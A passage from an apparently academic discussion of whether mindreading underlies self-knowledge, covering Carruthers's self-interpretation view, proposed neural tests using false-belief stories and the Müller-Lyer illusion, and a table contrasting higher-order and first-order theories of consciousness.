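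The result is puzzling on either view, because both kinds of trial seem to require mindreading. It may arise because the example stories differ in more than whose belief is in question. In Tom's story, "you" move the jar and the question is what Tom thinks now. In the other story, the jar falls by itself and the question is what "you" will expect later. The two tasks might also use the same ability but produce different firing patterns in the few neurons the electrodes reached.

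A better test of Carruthers's view would use attitudes the patients really have. Researchers could train a classifier to distinguish what Tom believes from what he hopes, then test it on the patients' own current beliefs and hopes. If the classifier still worked, that would support the idea of a shared ability.

Researchers could use a visual illusion to study a present state that the person knows to be misleading. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Researchers could ask a patient which line looks longer, and compare how the neurons fire then with how they fire when the lines really are unequal. This would show whether the neurons respond to a mismatch between reality and an experience the patient is having at the time. It would not test Carruthers's account, since he accepts that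 people can introspect perceptions.

Carruthers's view of self-knowledge also affects which higher-order theories can explain conscious beliefs. If people always have to interpret themselves to know what they believe, Rosenthal can still count their beliefs as conscious as long as the interpretation is unconscious. A stricter theory might require that the higher-order thought not depend on self-interpretation, which, combined with Carruthers's view, would imply that nobody has conscious beliefs.

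### Theories without this requirement

Most of the main alternatives to the higher-order thought theory don't require a concept of any mental state.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Concept of that kind of state needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | A thought that one is in the state | Yes |
| Higher-order perception | An "inner sense" that perceives the state | No |
| First-order representation | The state's detailed content is available to guide thought and action | No |
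| Global workspace | The state is available to many processes across the brain | No |
| Local recurrence | Activity in sensory areas can be enough | No |

Carruthers now holds a first-order theory. Defenders of the global workspace theory sometimes accept that people are aware of all their conscious states, but as Rosenthal points out, they don't make this awareness part of what consciousness is. On their theory, a patient who lost the concept of belief could no longer work out where Tom thinks the jar is, but could still consciously hear the question.
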